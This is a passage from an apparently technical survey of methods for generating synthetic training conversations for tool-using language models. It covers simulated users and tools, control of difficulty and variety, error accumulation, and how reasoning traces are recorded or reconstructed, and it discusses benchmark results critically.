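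To get the second kind of request, the method randomly picks some of the calls whose results feed another call and tells the writing model not to mention them. It then uses a statistical test to discard requests that still list their details in the order of the calls. Omitting calls can leave a request too vague, so a model then tries to predict the calls from the request alone. The method keeps the example only if the prediction contains all the values in the original calls.

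The team trained models on 2,000 examples from each version of the method and tested them on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley leaderboard. Models trained on the full method's data scored 28.5%, compared with 24.5% for the version whose requests transcribed every call. Most of that gap came from tasks with very long tool results, where the score fell from 31.0% to 20.0%. Without the step that predicts the calls from the request, the score was 25.4%. No version ran the calls on a real system, so the method ensures that the calls match the request but not that they would work. Where a real environment is available, Crouse and colleagues expect the method to do worse than methods that use one.

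*Emerging from Ground* (2026) starts from verified calls and obscures technical identifiers in the request, because real users don't know them. Mei Davis likewise asks for "the blue water bottle" without giving an item number. GPT-4o then checks that the request still matches the calls, so the procedure still relies on a model's judgment, although it was meant to reduce that reliance.

### Steering the difficulty

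A valid request teaches the student nothing if the student can already handle it or if it is far too hard. ToolACE measures difficulty by the student's average loss per token on the response, which is the loss that supervised fine-tuning lowers. It is computed for each example before the student trains on it, and a higher loss means a harder example. Liu, Huang and colleagues found that the loss tends to rise with the number of tools on offer, the number the task needs, and how much the user's wording differs from the tools' descriptions.

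The limits come from a small trial set. The loss on an example the student already answers correctly marks the lower limit, and a loss that remains high even after training on an example marks the upper one. During generation, a model plays the user and receives instructions based on these limits. If an example is too easy, the model must ask for something that needs more tools or is worded less like their descriptions. For example, a plain request for the registration date of amazon.com might become the comparison with netflix.com. If an example is too hard, the model must simplify it.

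The measure takes little compute because it needs only one pass through the text, whereas Tool-R0 needed eight attempts at each task. But it cannot distinguish a hard example from a faulty one, because the student also assigns a low probability to a wrong item number.

To test the effect of difficulty, the team sorted its finished data by loss and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the 60,000 easiest, middle and hardest examples. To test variety, it sorted the tools into 30 groups and trained the model on about 30,000 examples with tools from 6, 14 or all 30 of them. The scores below are percentages on an earlier version of the Berkeley leaderboard, mostly for single calls:

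| Training data | Tool use | Irrelevance detection | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 91.13 | 90.42 | 90.47 |
| Medium | 91.21 | 88.75 | 90.71 |
| Hard | 90.80 | 86.25 | 89.65 |
| 6 groups of tools | 88.34 | 87.92 | 88.18 |
| 14 groups | 88.20 | 88.75 | 88.35 |
| 30 groups | 88.24 | 88.75 | 88.41 |

These differences are very small. The same model scored about 75% before this training, so even the worst of the six datasets gave it most of the benefit. Medium-difficulty examples beat easy ones by 0.24 points, and 30 groups of tools beat 6 by 0.23. For comparison, *GENESISFUNC* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trained another 8-billion-parameter model three times, and its scores on a similar part of the leaderboard had a standard deviation of 0.42 points. Training on the hardest examples gave somewhat worse results, mainly because the model became more likely to call a tool when none fitted.

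This experiment gives little support to Liu, Huang and colleagues' conclusion that variety of tools plays a critical role. Accuracy at using tools fell slightly, from 88.34% to 88.24%, and the whole gain came from irrelevance detection. The experiment was also a weak test. If the groups were about equal in size, the least varied set still drew on some 5,000 tools, which may be plenty for learning to write single calls.

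### Variety against quantity

Studies from 2026 find larger effects, and they mostly test tasks that take several steps with unfamiliar tools. The most extensive is the one by Szot and colleagues, who generated 458,752 tasks and trained 849 models of four sizes on different selections. The number of tasks in a selection is

$$N=A\cdot T\cdot S,$$

where $A$ is the number of apps, $T$ the number of different requests per app, and $S$ the number of different databases for each request. A budget of 4,096 tasks could therefore pay for 512 requests in each of 8 apps, or for 64 requests in each of 64 apps. A third option is to repeat a request such as "buy a red mug" in shops with different stock and different customers.

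As the budget grew, adding apps and databases became more useful than adding requests. Adding irrelevant records to the databases, which makes the right one harder to find, also became more useful. The team fitted a formula to the smaller training runs and used it to predict the results of the largest, which took up to 16 times as much computation. Its average error was 0.03 on a normalized score, compared with 0.17 for a formula that counted only tasks. The same model wrote all 64 apps, in eight categories chosen by the researchers, so the study covers limited variety. It also left out conversations in which the user has to supply missing information.

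In *Beyond Quantity*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) got a large gain from very little data. They treated each MCP server as a cluster of related tools and chose servers that together covered as many functions as possible. They also used a record of earlier examples to steer the teacher towards subjects and ways of reasoning that were still rare. Training a 30-billion-parameter coding model on 500 of these trajectories raised its score on Berkeley's multi-turn tasks from 29.41% to 36.66%, compared with 30.25% for 500 trajectories generated without these features. Ten times as much of the varied data raised the score to 40.44%. Several rival datasets gave worse results as the team used more of their examples.

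The comparison does not isolate the choice of tools. Without the selection of servers, the score was 34.72%, and without the steering it was 33.64%, so each accounts for only two or three points. The team measures variety by entropy,

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of examples that belong to cluster $k$. If all examples use one server, $H$ is zero, and if they are spread evenly over $K$ servers, it is $\log K$. The varied data scored 4.25 and the baseline 2.15. With logarithms to base 2, this corresponds to an even spread over about 19 servers and over 4 or 5.

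The same measure is less convincing when applied to ways of reasoning. Its value of 8.97 is almost exactly $\log_2 500$, the value for 500 examples that each have a different label. A model made up these labels as it went along, so the high score may reflect its choice of words more than real differences in reasoning.

The DIVE experiments gave similar results to those of Szot and colleagues. Adding variety improved results on unfamiliar tasks and tools more than adding examples did, even when the more varied set had only a quarter as much data. A model trained on the same amount of data from a fixed set of search and browsing tools did well on similar research tasks but gained little or got worse elsewhere. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to rigid habits such as always searching and then opening a page.

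More examples per tool help at first. GENESISFUNC generated 1, 5 or 10 conversations for each of its 1,000 tools. Accuracy on the Berkeley leaderboard rose substantially between 1 and 5 but only modestly between 5 and 10. However, the tools came from the leaderboard's own test set, so these scores partly reflect familiarity with them. The next experiment gives an idea of how much that can matter. Adding the tools from ACEBench, another benchmark, to the training data raised the model's ACEBench score from 78.64% to 81.87%, but changed its scores on the Berkeley leaderboard and a third benchmark by less than one point.

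## Simulating conversations between a user, an assistant and its tools

Once the tools and the request exist, a model has to carry out the task. One model can do this alone if the request contains everything the assistant needs, but customers rarely write that way. A customer might first say only that she wants to return something, then give her order number when the assistant asks for it, and confirm the return at the end. To produce conversations like this, developers assign the roles to separate language models and let them exchange messages.

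### What each model receives

A user simulator plays the customer, and an assistant model plays the part that the student will later learn. The assistant's calls go either to real code or to a tool simulator, a model that makes up the results. A checker then reads the finished conversation and decides whether to keep it. The information is typically divided like this:

| Role | Receives | Does not receive |
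|---|---|---|
| User simulator | The customer's goal and personal details, often a persona, and the messages so far | The tools and the calls that solve the task |
| Assistant | The tool schemas, the policy, the messages and the tool results | The customer's written goal and the full database |
| Tool or tool simulator | The call and, in the better designs, the current records | The customer's goal |
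| Checker | The whole conversation and the expected outcome | |

Because of these gaps in knowledge, the models need to exchange information. If one model wrote every part, it would have the item number before the look-up that should supply it, and it would have no reason to ask Mei Davis anything.

The user simulator writes a message, and the assistant either replies or calls a tool. If it calls a tool, it receives the result and then either replies or makes another call. Once it replies, the user simulator writes the next message.

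Pipelines differ in how they end this loop. *APIGen-MT* (Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instructs the user simulator to write a stop marker once the customer's goal is satisfied. ToolACE, by Liu and colleagues, runs each conversation to a target number of turns. StateGen, a PayPal system described in *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Khedar, Eshita and colleagues, 2026), stops when the assistant takes a closing action or after ten customer messages, and allows at most five tool calls per message.

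A simulated customer cannot see the database, so if the assistant says it has opened a return but never made the function call, the customer may accept the claim and end the conversation. The customer's stop marker is therefore weak evidence of success, and the pipeline needs a separate check that the task was completed.

### A blueprint, then a conversation

APIGen-MT, from Salesforce, generates its examples in the two simulated businesses of τ-bench, a shop and an airline. The tools run on real code; 15 look up information and 13 change the database. Before each conversation begins, the method creates what Prabhakar and colleagues call a blueprint, which defines the correct outcome. It contains an instruction for the simulated customer, the calls that fulfil it, and the facts the assistant must tell the customer.

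To choose the calls, a program links two tools if one can use the other's output and the policy allows both in the same task. It then selects tools by taking a random walk along these links. A model receives these tools with some database records, policy rules, a persona and a few example tasks, and writes the blueprint. The blueprint mainly lists calls that change the database, so the assistant can look things up in its own way.

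Code checks the format of each blueprint, runs its calls and records how the database changes. The team also turned the written policies into small test programs that catch violations, including ones that arise only when one action follows another. A committee of models then compares the recorded changes with the customer's instruction. Each member gives 0 or 1 for correctness, completeness, whether the customer would get the requested information, and whether the task is plausible and not trivial. If the majority rejects a blueprint, a model summarizes the objections and the writing model tries again, up to three times for the shop and five for the airline. With this feedback, 70% of the blueprints passed, compared with 28% without it. Some of that gain may come from the writing model learning what the committee accepts, since the same kind of model writes and judges.

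The conversation starts only then, with OpenAI's gpt-4o as the assistant. The user simulator has instructions to write one line at a time, reveal only what the current step requires, and invent nothing. The pipeline attempts each task up to three times and keeps every distinct attempt that leaves the database in the blueprint's final state and gives the customer the listed facts. The simulations had a success rate of 67%. The average trajectory contains seven tool calls and six customer messages.

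The team trained models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on these conversations and older function-calling data. The largest model solved 56.2% of τ-bench tasks, compared with 38.2% for Llama 3.1 70B and 52.9% for gpt-4o. It scored 75.1% on the multi-turn tasks in the third version of the Berkeley leaderboard, where gpt-4o scored at most 47.6%. Even the 8-billion-parameter model scored 46.7% on τ-bench and 69.3% on the Berkeley tasks.

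The student thus beat the model that had played the assistant in its training data. One reason is that the data was filtered to keep gpt-4o's successes and remove its failures. Another is that the student trained in the same shop and airline settings, with the same tools and policies, that τ-bench uses for testing. The Berkeley tasks use other tools, so the gain there is better evidence of a general skill, although the older data may have contributed to it. However, the 8-billion-parameter model often called a tool when none fitted the request. It correctly made no call in 64.1% of such cases, compared with 90.1% for a later ToolACE model of the same size.

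### Simulated tools at scale

APIGen-MT works only where the tools and database already exist. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model with about 1 trillion parameters, describes a pipeline without that restriction. The team collected more than 3,000 real MCP tools. It then had a model invent over 20,000 more by dividing broad fields, such as financial trading and robot control, into specific applications and writing tools for each.

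The pipeline combines different sets of these tools with different instructions to create thousands of assistants. For each assistant, a model writes tasks, from simple to complex, and a rubric for each task. The rubric lists the criteria for success, the expected pattern of tool use, and points at which to check progress. Simulated users with different communication styles then talk to the assistant.

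A tool simulator answers the calls. It keeps a record of the simulated world and updates it after each call, so early actions affect later results. It also adds controlled randomness, which produces partial failures and unusual cases as well as successes. At the end, a model judge checks the trajectory against the rubric and keeps it only if it passes. The pipeline generated tens of thousands of training examples.

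Compared with a blueprint, a rubric can accept several valid solutions and cover tools for which no code exists. But a model has to interpret the rubric, and the outcome it grades exists only inside the simulation. Kimi Team acknowledge that simulated tools have limited fidelity, and they used real code and test suites for programming tasks. The finished model scored 66.1 on τ²-Bench. The report credits the data with significant improvements in tool use, but it doesn't compare models trained with and without that data. The model also went through reinforcement learning, so the score doesn't show how much the simulated conversations contributed.

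### Repeated sampling, whole drafts and real servers

ToolACE also has models play the user, the assistant and the tools, but it generates each of the assistant's actions several times and accepts the action only if the decisions agree. At every step the assistant can call a tool, ask for information, summarize a result or answer without tools.

Requiring agreement filters out most random errors. Suppose an assistant chooses wrongly 10% of the time and the pipeline samples three independent actions. All three are right 72.9% of the time and make the same mistake at most 0.1% of the time, so less than 0.2% of the unanimous decisions are wrong. But if the model misreads a schema the same way every time, all three samples agree on the mistake. The method also tends to discard steps where either of two actions would be reasonable.

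In *ToolACE-MT*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) object to generating conversations turn by turn. A model must reread the whole conversation to write each new message, which takes a lot of compute. The developer has little control over how long or difficult the conversation becomes. The assistant also has to act without knowing what the user will ask for later, so the quality of the data depends heavily on the model playing the assistant.

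Their method drafts the whole conversation first. A model plans two to five subtasks, with the tools and number of steps for each, and then writes a rough version in which the user supplies every necessary value at once. Further passes make it more realistic. One kind of pass replaces a turn with several new ones. For example, it might remove the order number from the user's first message so that the assistant has to ask for it. Others introduce a failed call, a missing tool or small talk. A second kind of pass blanks out a few turns at random and has a model rewrite them to fit the rest. A model judge then chooses between the old and new versions. Finally, rules and models check the finished conversation.

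Zeng and colleagues generated 8,000 examples with this method and 8,000 by turn-by-turn simulation, using gpt-4o and the same pool of tools, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on each set:

| | Turn-by-turn simulation | Whole draft |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 8,000 examples | $1,737 | $1,380 |
| Share passing the final check | 61.1% | 72.3% |
| Berkeley multi-turn tasks | 31.38% | 40.25% |
| Berkeley irrelevance detection | 90.11% | 72.83% |
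| τ-bench | 15.9% | 20.6% |

Drafting was cheaper and gave better results on multi-turn tasks, but a large fall in irrelevance detection offset much of that gain. The overall Berkeley scores were only about a point apart, at 64.17% and 65.41%. Without the later passes and the final check, the multi-turn score fell to 20.88%. The comparison leaves out conversations that run on real code, where drafting would be weaker because a model that writes a call and its result together can make the result fit the plan, while a real database may return something else.

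In *TOUCAN*, Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues (2025) used live tools instead of simulated ones. They started with about 2,800 MCP servers and kept 495, after removing those that needed a password or key, could not be reached over the internet, or returned errors in a trial. Five models wrote tasks for these servers, and three of them also carried out the tasks with real calls. The resulting dataset has 1,527,259 trajectories.

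Toucan's tools are more realistic than its users. In its 567,262 multi-turn conversations, the model that generates the trajectory either splits a complicated task into a series of questions or reads a finished conversation and adds a follow-up. There is no separate customer with a hidden goal, so the assistant gets less practice at finding out what someone wants.

Even so, the extra turns mattered. When the team trained a 14-billion-parameter model on single-turn examples alone, its Berkeley score rose from 57.69% to 60.16%, but its score on τ-bench's retail tasks fell from 44.46% to 36.95%. Adding examples in which no tool fits and more varied versions of the tasks brought the retail score back to 43.70%, and adding multi-turn conversations raised it to 48.48%. Each step also added data, so some of the gain may have come from the larger training set. Still, the initial fall suggests that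 training only on single-turn examples can make a model worse at conversation.

Calls to real servers are slow and expensive, and excluding services that need an account leaves out widely used ones such as Notion and GitHub. Xu and colleagues themselves plan to train a model that simulates tool results.

### Tools that forget

A tool simulator can easily write a plausible result, but keeping all the results in a conversation consistent is harder. After Mei Davis's return, a second look-up should show the status "return requested". A simulator that receives only the schema and the latest call has no record of the return, so it may report the order as delivered or invent a different bottle at a different price. The assistant must then either point out the contradiction or ignore it, and a student model trained on responses that ignore contradictions learns to do the same. Invented facts also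 spread through the conversation because later messages and calls build on them.

StateGen tries to prevent this by keeping an explicit record of the simulated world, such as account balances and transactions. If $S_{t-1}$ is the record before call $a_t$, one model produces the result $r_t$ from both, and a second model, the state manager, updates the record:

$$r_t\sim \text{Tool}(S_{t-1},a_t),\qquad S_t=\text{Manager}(S_{t-1},a_t,r_t).$$

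The record may contain only the facts it started with and those added by calls with permission to change the data. If the record contains no matching payment, the tool simulator must return an error.

In 49,331 conversations, a model judge gave an average of 9.66 out of 10 for avoiding invented tool calls, parameters and results, but only 5.52 for achieving the customer's goal. In a more specialized set of conversations about customer management, the score for avoiding inventions was 8.62. Khedar and colleagues attribute the 9.66 to the state manager, but the evidence for this is limited. The judge assessed whether the assistant had invented something, not whether the tool simulator had, and the paper has no comparison run without the state manager and no comparison of the judge's scores with human ratings. The state manager is itself a language model, and Khedar and colleagues expect it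 to make mistakes in complicated updates, such as a transaction that fails halfway. Environments written in code avoid this problem because an ordinary database stores the changes.

Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *SynthTools*, compared their tool simulator with real programs. In the simulator, code first checks that a call has the right format, and a model checks its meaning, for instance that the start date comes before the end date. If the call is valid, a model writes the result using a description of the current state. The test used 20 tools from ACEBench, a benchmark whose tools are programs with predictable behaviour. The simulator matched the programs in 151 of 161 calls (94%), and matched them on every call for 14 of the tools. Most mismatches concerned the order of checks, such as whether a tool verifies the user's login before or after the parameters.

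With this sample size, the true rate could be from about 89% to 97%. The programs were also simpler than live services, which can change or fail without explanation, and the simulator started with an accurate description of the state. The test therefore measured whether a model can apply a known record to a call more than whether it can maintain that record through a long conversation. If each result were right 94% of the time, only about 65% of seven-call conversations would have every result right.

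Training with imperfect tools can still improve a model. Castellani and colleagues generated 73,883 tools, and further training on trajectories with tools from this collection raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 43.2% to 53.8% on the Berkeley leaderboard's user-contributed functions and from 76.1% to 81.3% on API-Bank, a test with working versions of common services. The baseline was the same model before this training, so the results don't show whether real tools would have helped more. Simia, another pipeline from 2025, also uses a model to simulate the tools. Castellani and colleagues classify it as able to handle complex tools but harder to extend to new fields.

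### Users who are too helpful

Simulated customers make the assistant's work too easy. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulators were more cooperative than the people and more alike in style. They tended to give all their information at the start, and when the assistant made a mistake, they quietly adapted where a person would have objected.

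The team combined six measures into an index of similarity to people, scored out of 100. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. The simulators were particularly weak on communication style, where the best scored 60.8 and people scored 87.4. The gap in task outcomes was smaller. When gpt-4o played the customer, the assistant's success rates differed from those with people by an average of about 10 percentage points across difficulty levels, compared with about 8 between groups of people. The participants were paid to act out written instructions, so real customers with their own problems may differ even more from the simulators.

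A simulated customer can give away the solution if its instruction contains too much. If the instruction includes the item number of the water bottle, for example, the simulator may state it, and the assistant never has to look it up. APIGen-MT's prompt forbids the user simulator to reveal everything at once, but the way the pipeline selects the customer's messages favors disclosure. To keep the customer from drifting away from its instructions, the pipeline generates four versions of each message and has a model choose the best. The scoring prompt gives full marks for providing correct personal and order details and a lower mark for an answer such as "I don't remember". In a test on retail tasks, this selection raised gpt-4o's average success from 62.8% to 67.0% and reduced the variance over five trials from 11.1 to 2.6, so it made the customer more consistent but probably also easier to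 serve.

Filtering for success can add to the problem, because it favours easy simulated users as well as easy tasks. StateGen gives its users traits such as impatience and distrust, and the share of conversations that reached the goal ranged from 51.2% to 67.0% depending on the persona. If a pipeline generated equal numbers of conversations for each persona and kept only the successes, the easiest persona would contribute about 31% more examples than the hardest.

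Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether the realism of the simulated user affects the trained assistant. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user, and had 283 people compare the results. People preferred the assistant trained with a model only prompted to play a user over the original assistant 51% of the time, which is no detectable improvement. They preferred the one trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages over the original 58% of the time.

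Better prompts made up about half of the difference between the plain role-player and the fine-tuned simulator. On a separate test built from real conversations, the original assistant met 51.1% of the requirements. Training with the plain role-player raised this to 53.6%, using real opening messages raised it to 56.6%, and adding personas raised it to 57.7%. Training with the fine-tuned simulator raised it to 61.5%. Most of the improvement from better prompts therefore came from the real opening messages. Personas, which are also the subject of *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), added only about one point. Using a larger role-playing model brought no further gain.

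These experiments used open conversation without tools, and the choice of simulator made no significant difference in mathematics and programming, where there is usually a correct answer. Tool use falls between the two. Mei Davis's manner affects how the assistant finds out which item she means, but not what the correct refund is. There is also no ready-made replacement for the role-player. UserLM-8B, a simulator fine-tuned on real chat messages in much the same way, scored only 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, well below the best general models. Chat logs contain few people trying to return an order, so a customer service simulator probably needs to be trained on customer service records.

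### How errors accumulate with length

Mistakes by the assistant, the tools and the user all become more likely as a conversation gets longer. If each step is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that all $n$ steps are correct is $p^n$. At 97% per step,

$$0.97^{20}\approx 0.54,$$

so only 54% of 20-step trajectories are free of error. At 40 steps the figure is 30%. To get 90% of the 20-step trajectories right, each step would have to be correct 99.5% of the time, which means cutting the error rate to about a sixth.

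The 97% figure is an illustration, but it is close to what APIGen-MT's results imply. Its seven tool calls and six customer messages make 13 steps, and $0.97^{13}$ is 67%, the same as its simulation success rate. The match is partly luck, since an assistant can recover from some mistakes and others do not affect the outcome.

Errors are also not independent in practice, because an invented transaction in the third step can make the next ten steps wrong. At the same average error rate, this clustering leaves more trajectories without errors than the formula predicts, but the faulty ones contain more wrong steps.

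Checking the final outcome removes many of the faulty trajectories. Long tasks fail more often, so the check also leaves fewer of them in the data, as rejection sampling does with hard tasks generally. When no program can check the outcome, the faulty trajectories remain unless a model judge detects the mistake.

One solution is to check the parts before joining them. APIGen-MT builds its longest tasks by combining short blueprints that have already passed and share the same simulated customer. It runs the policy tests again on the combined calls, in case one part returns an order that another cancels. A model then writes a single instruction for the whole task. If a model had to write three parts in one attempt, and each passed 70% of the time, all three would pass only 34% of the time. Checking them separately lets the pipeline replace a faulty part and keep the other two.

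## Writing the reasoning that accompanies the calls

Most trajectories also contain reasoning traces. Developers can use a database to check whether a call was right, but they have no such reference for the reasoning, since many texts can lead to the same call. They get the traces by recording a teacher model as it works, by searching over several lines of action, or by having a model explain a call already known to be correct.

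### Recording a single attempt

The simplest method is to prompt a teacher to write a thought before each call, as in ReAct, and save everything it writes. FireAct and AgentTuning, both from 2023, fine-tuned Llama 2 models on trajectories GPT-4 wrote in this style. Agent-FLAN (2024) turned such trajectories into ordinary conversation, so that less of the student's training went into learning a rigid format.

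Recorded reasoning became much longer with reasoning models, which write at length before they answer. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), for example, describes models trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning users can read. An important advantage of a recorded trace is that the teacher wrote each thought with only the information available at that step, which is also what the student will have.

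### Searching over several lines of action

A single attempt often fails, and then there is no correct trajectory to record. For ToolBench, Qin and colleagues had ChatGPT search for a solution to each request:

1. ChatGPT writes a thought of at most five sentences and a call, and a program runs the call.
2. ChatGPT reads the result and takes the next step from there.
3. Once it has enough information, it calls a special function that submits its answer, and the search ends. If it sees no way forward, it uses the same function to give up.
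4. After it gives up, the program returns to an earlier step, shows ChatGPT the actions it has already tried there, and asks for a different one.

Suppose the task is to find out whether amazon.com or netflix.com was registered first. The model looks up amazon.com, then tries "netflix" without ".com", gets an error and ends the attempt. The program returns to the point after the first look-up and shows the model the failed call. The model then tries netflix.com, without having to look up amazon.com again.

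This is a depth-first search, because it follows one line to its end before it tries another. A classical version generates several candidates at each step and ranks them. Qin and colleagues skipped the ranking because the first candidate was usually the best, and comparing candidates in pairs would have needed many more calls to ChatGPT. If the model never abandons a line, the search is identical to ReAct.

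In 2023, the team compared the search with a single ReAct attempt and with repeated attempts that cost as much as the search. The figures are the percentages of requests that passed:

| Method | One service | Several from one category | Several from one collection | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 37.8 | 40.6 | 27.6 | 35.3 |
| Repeated attempts | 49.4 | 49.4 | 34.6 | 44.5 |
| Depth-first search | 58.0 | 70.6 | 62.8 | 63.8 |

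If every request had a 35.3% chance of success, two independent attempts would solve 58% of them. Repeated attempts solved only 44.5%, so the failures must be concentrated on certain requests, where starting over tends to lead to the same mistake. The search avoids this by prompting the model for a different action and keeping the steps that worked.

ChatGPT judged the attempts and agreed with people 87.1% of the time. Its rules also passed an attempt if the model gave up after trying all the tools and finding nothing useful, so a pass did not always mean the model had found an answer.

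The search improved the training data, but training on the successful paths it found did not teach the student model to find such paths reliably on the first try. The student, a 7-billion-parameter model, passed 66.7% of test requests when it was allowed to search but only 29.0% in a single attempt. ChatGPT passed 64.8% with search and 40.2% in a single attempt.

The reasoning on such a path can also be misleading. After a step back, ChatGPT writes its next thought with the failed actions still in its context. If the training example contains only the successful path, the student is trained on a thought that avoids a dead end missing from the example. Going back restores the text but doesn't undo what the calls changed in the outside world. That is harmless for look-ups, but if the abandoned path had processed the return of Mei Davis's water bottle, the program would have to reset the shop's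 database.

### Explaining a call after the fact

Some datasets contain correct calls but no reasoning. A developer can give a model each request and its call and ask for reasoning that connects them. STaR's rationalization step did the same with questions and their correct answers.

The explanation can easily use information that the assistant did not yet have. Suppose Mei Davis had not given an order number and her account listed three orders. In the stored trajectory, the assistant happened to open order #W2890441 first and found the bottle in it. A model that sees the whole trajectory might explain the call with "The blue water bottle is in order #W2890441, so I'll open that one." At that step, the assistant could not have known which order contained the bottle. In a better trace, the assistant would note that there are three orders and start checking them.

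A checker that compares the trace with the database would flag no errors, because every statement in the trace is true. But the training loss covers the reasoning, so the student model learns to generate claims about an order's contents before looking the order up. For a new customer, it would often generate the wrong order just as confidently.

One precaution is to limit the explaining model's input. A prompt in *Automated Skill Discovery for Language Agents through Exploration and Iterative Feedback* (2025) provides only the instruction, the earlier actions, the current observation and the action to explain. This hides later results, but the action still reveals what was chosen. In the example above, the call contains the order number, and the model may generate a made-up reason for choosing that order.

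Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how strongly a known answer shapes the reasoning. For a question $Q$, an answer $A$ and a trace $R$, they compute

$$\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t}\Big[H\big(p(\cdot\mid Q,R_{<t})\big)-H\big(p(\cdot\mid Q,A,R_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token. A high value means that seeing the answer made the model much more certain of what to write at each step. The student has to write the same text without that help.

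Telling the model not to reveal the answer made its traces depend on the answer more. On a normalized scale, dependence rose from 47.5 to 52.7, although the overlap in wording fell slightly, from 41.9 to 40.5. Peng and colleagues suggest that a model has to keep track of the answer in order to avoid it. They instead had the model first write an outline of steps, such as planning, retrieving and checking, without specific values, and then fill it in. This lowered dependence to 33.3.

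They also compared students on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, after training on 16,000 examples. Plain after-the-fact reasoning did only slightly worse than recorded reasoning, and the outline method did better than both. With one teacher, recorded reasoning scored 45.2, plain after-the-fact reasoning 44.0, and the outline method 48.2. With another teacher, the scores were 37.8, 35.4 and 39.6. Fine-tuning the model that writes the outlines raised the outline method's scores to 55.1 and 44.0.

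In another of their results, an 8-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, fell from 70.0% to 33.3% after training on 100,000 plain explanations. Much of the fall probably comes from the choice of training topics, because the data contained little comparable mathematics and even the best method reached only 44.2%, a difference of about three of the 30 problems. None of these tests involved tool calls.

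A developer can also use an explanation without training the student to reproduce it. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (October 2026) gives the student written rationales as temporary hints during reinforcement learning. The hints help turn failed attempts into useful ones, and the method never trains the student directly on the text of the hints.

### Reasoning that continues between calls

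Reasoning models needed a new format for tool use because DeepSeek-R1's format deleted the reasoning when the next message arrived. Each tool result is a new message, so a model using this format had to think through the whole problem again after every call.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) describes a model that reasons and calls tools within a single trajectory. The reasoning stays in the context as tool results arrive and is removed only when the user sends a new message, while the calls and their results remain. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (December 2025) describes the same rule.

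In Mei Davis's case, the assistant's note that the policy allows a return would still be in its context when it made the second call. If she then asked about another item, the note would be deleted but the order record would remain. Some programs that run agents pass tool results to the model as user messages, which deletes the reasoning after every call. DeepSeek-AI recommends using the model without reasoning in these programs.

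The training data has to follow the same rule. If a conversation with several customer messages forms one long training sequence, the student learns to write later replies with earlier reasoning in its context, but that reasoning will be missing when the student is in use. The developer can avoid this by making a separate sequence for each customer message and leaving out any reasoning that came before that message.

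DeepSeek-AI had examples of reasoning without tools and of tool use without reasoning, but needed examples that combined them, so it used a prompt to generate them. For programming problems, the prompt tells the model to call a Python tool up to 20 times during its reasoning, and to make no more calls once it presents the solution. The model managed this only some of the time, but that was enough to start reinforcement learning, which needs some successful attempts to build on.

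Developers also decide which examples contain reasoning. In the training data for the models in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), all the tool-use examples included reasoning, while general conversations came both with and without it.

### When the teacher's reasoning is hidden

Some companies sell access to reasoning models but do not show the full reasoning. The developer receives the calls, the answer and perhaps a short summary. Training on these alone can be harmful, at least in mathematics.

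In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model. Training on the full reasoning raised the student's average score on four mathematics tests from 56.7% to 66.3%. Training on only the final step-by-step explanations lowered it from 56.7% to 49.5%. These explanations leave out the failed attempts and corrections that the student needs to be trained on. Removing the reasoning may do less harm for simple function calls, which require less of it.

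One solution is to switch to a teacher with visible reasoning, even if it is less capable. Another is to have a second model reconstruct the missing reasoning, but this brings back the problems of after-the-fact explanation. Peng and colleagues tested a similar setup, in which one model produced polished answers and another wrote reasoning for them.

The student can also write the reasoning itself, without seeing the teacher's calls. Rejection sampling then keeps only the reasoning that leads to the same calls as the teacher's. Some bad reasoning will get through, but none of it draws on later results. *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (2025) applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning. It rewards only the final answer and the format of the reasoning, so the model doesn't need written traces to imitate. The resulting models outperformed existing ones on the Berkeley leaderboard and two other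 tool-use benchmarks.

### How much reasoning a call needs

A short thought can greatly improve a single call, while a long one can ruin it. Qi (2026), in *Brief Is Better*, gave small models 200 tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard, each with two to four tools to choose from, and cut off their reasoning after a set number of tokens. These are the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, in percent of tasks:

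| Reasoning limit (tokens) | Correct | Wrong tool | Invented tool | Wrong arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0 | 30.5 | 3.0 | 19.5 |
| 32 | 64.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 32.0 |
| 128 | 51.5 | 10.5 | 8.5 | 29.0 |
| 256 | 25.0 | 28.0 | 18.0 | 27.5 |

With 32 tokens of reasoning, the model almost always chose the right tool, apparently because it began by stating what it needed, but it did not get better at filling in the arguments. A fixed template that starts with the tool's name and main arguments reached the same 64.0% and eliminated invented tools.

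Qi concludes that long reasoning misdirects the model, but Qwen2.5 may have done worse with it simply because it never stopped on its own and always used its full allowance. In one task about the weather, it ended up calling a nonexistent tool for photosynthesis, which suggests that it had finished the task and drifted to another subject. Phi-3-mini, which often stopped by itself, also did worse with long reasoning than with short, but still better than with none.

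Larger models trained to reason at length benefit from reasoning when they use tools, especially on long tasks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* compares the same model with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the score only from 77.2 to 80.3 on τ²-Bench, but from 26.5 to 38.0 on MCP-Mark and from 25.6 to 35.2 on Tool-Decathlon, two benchmarks with many different tools. The model also checked its work too often, and some trajectories exceeded its 128,000-token context window.

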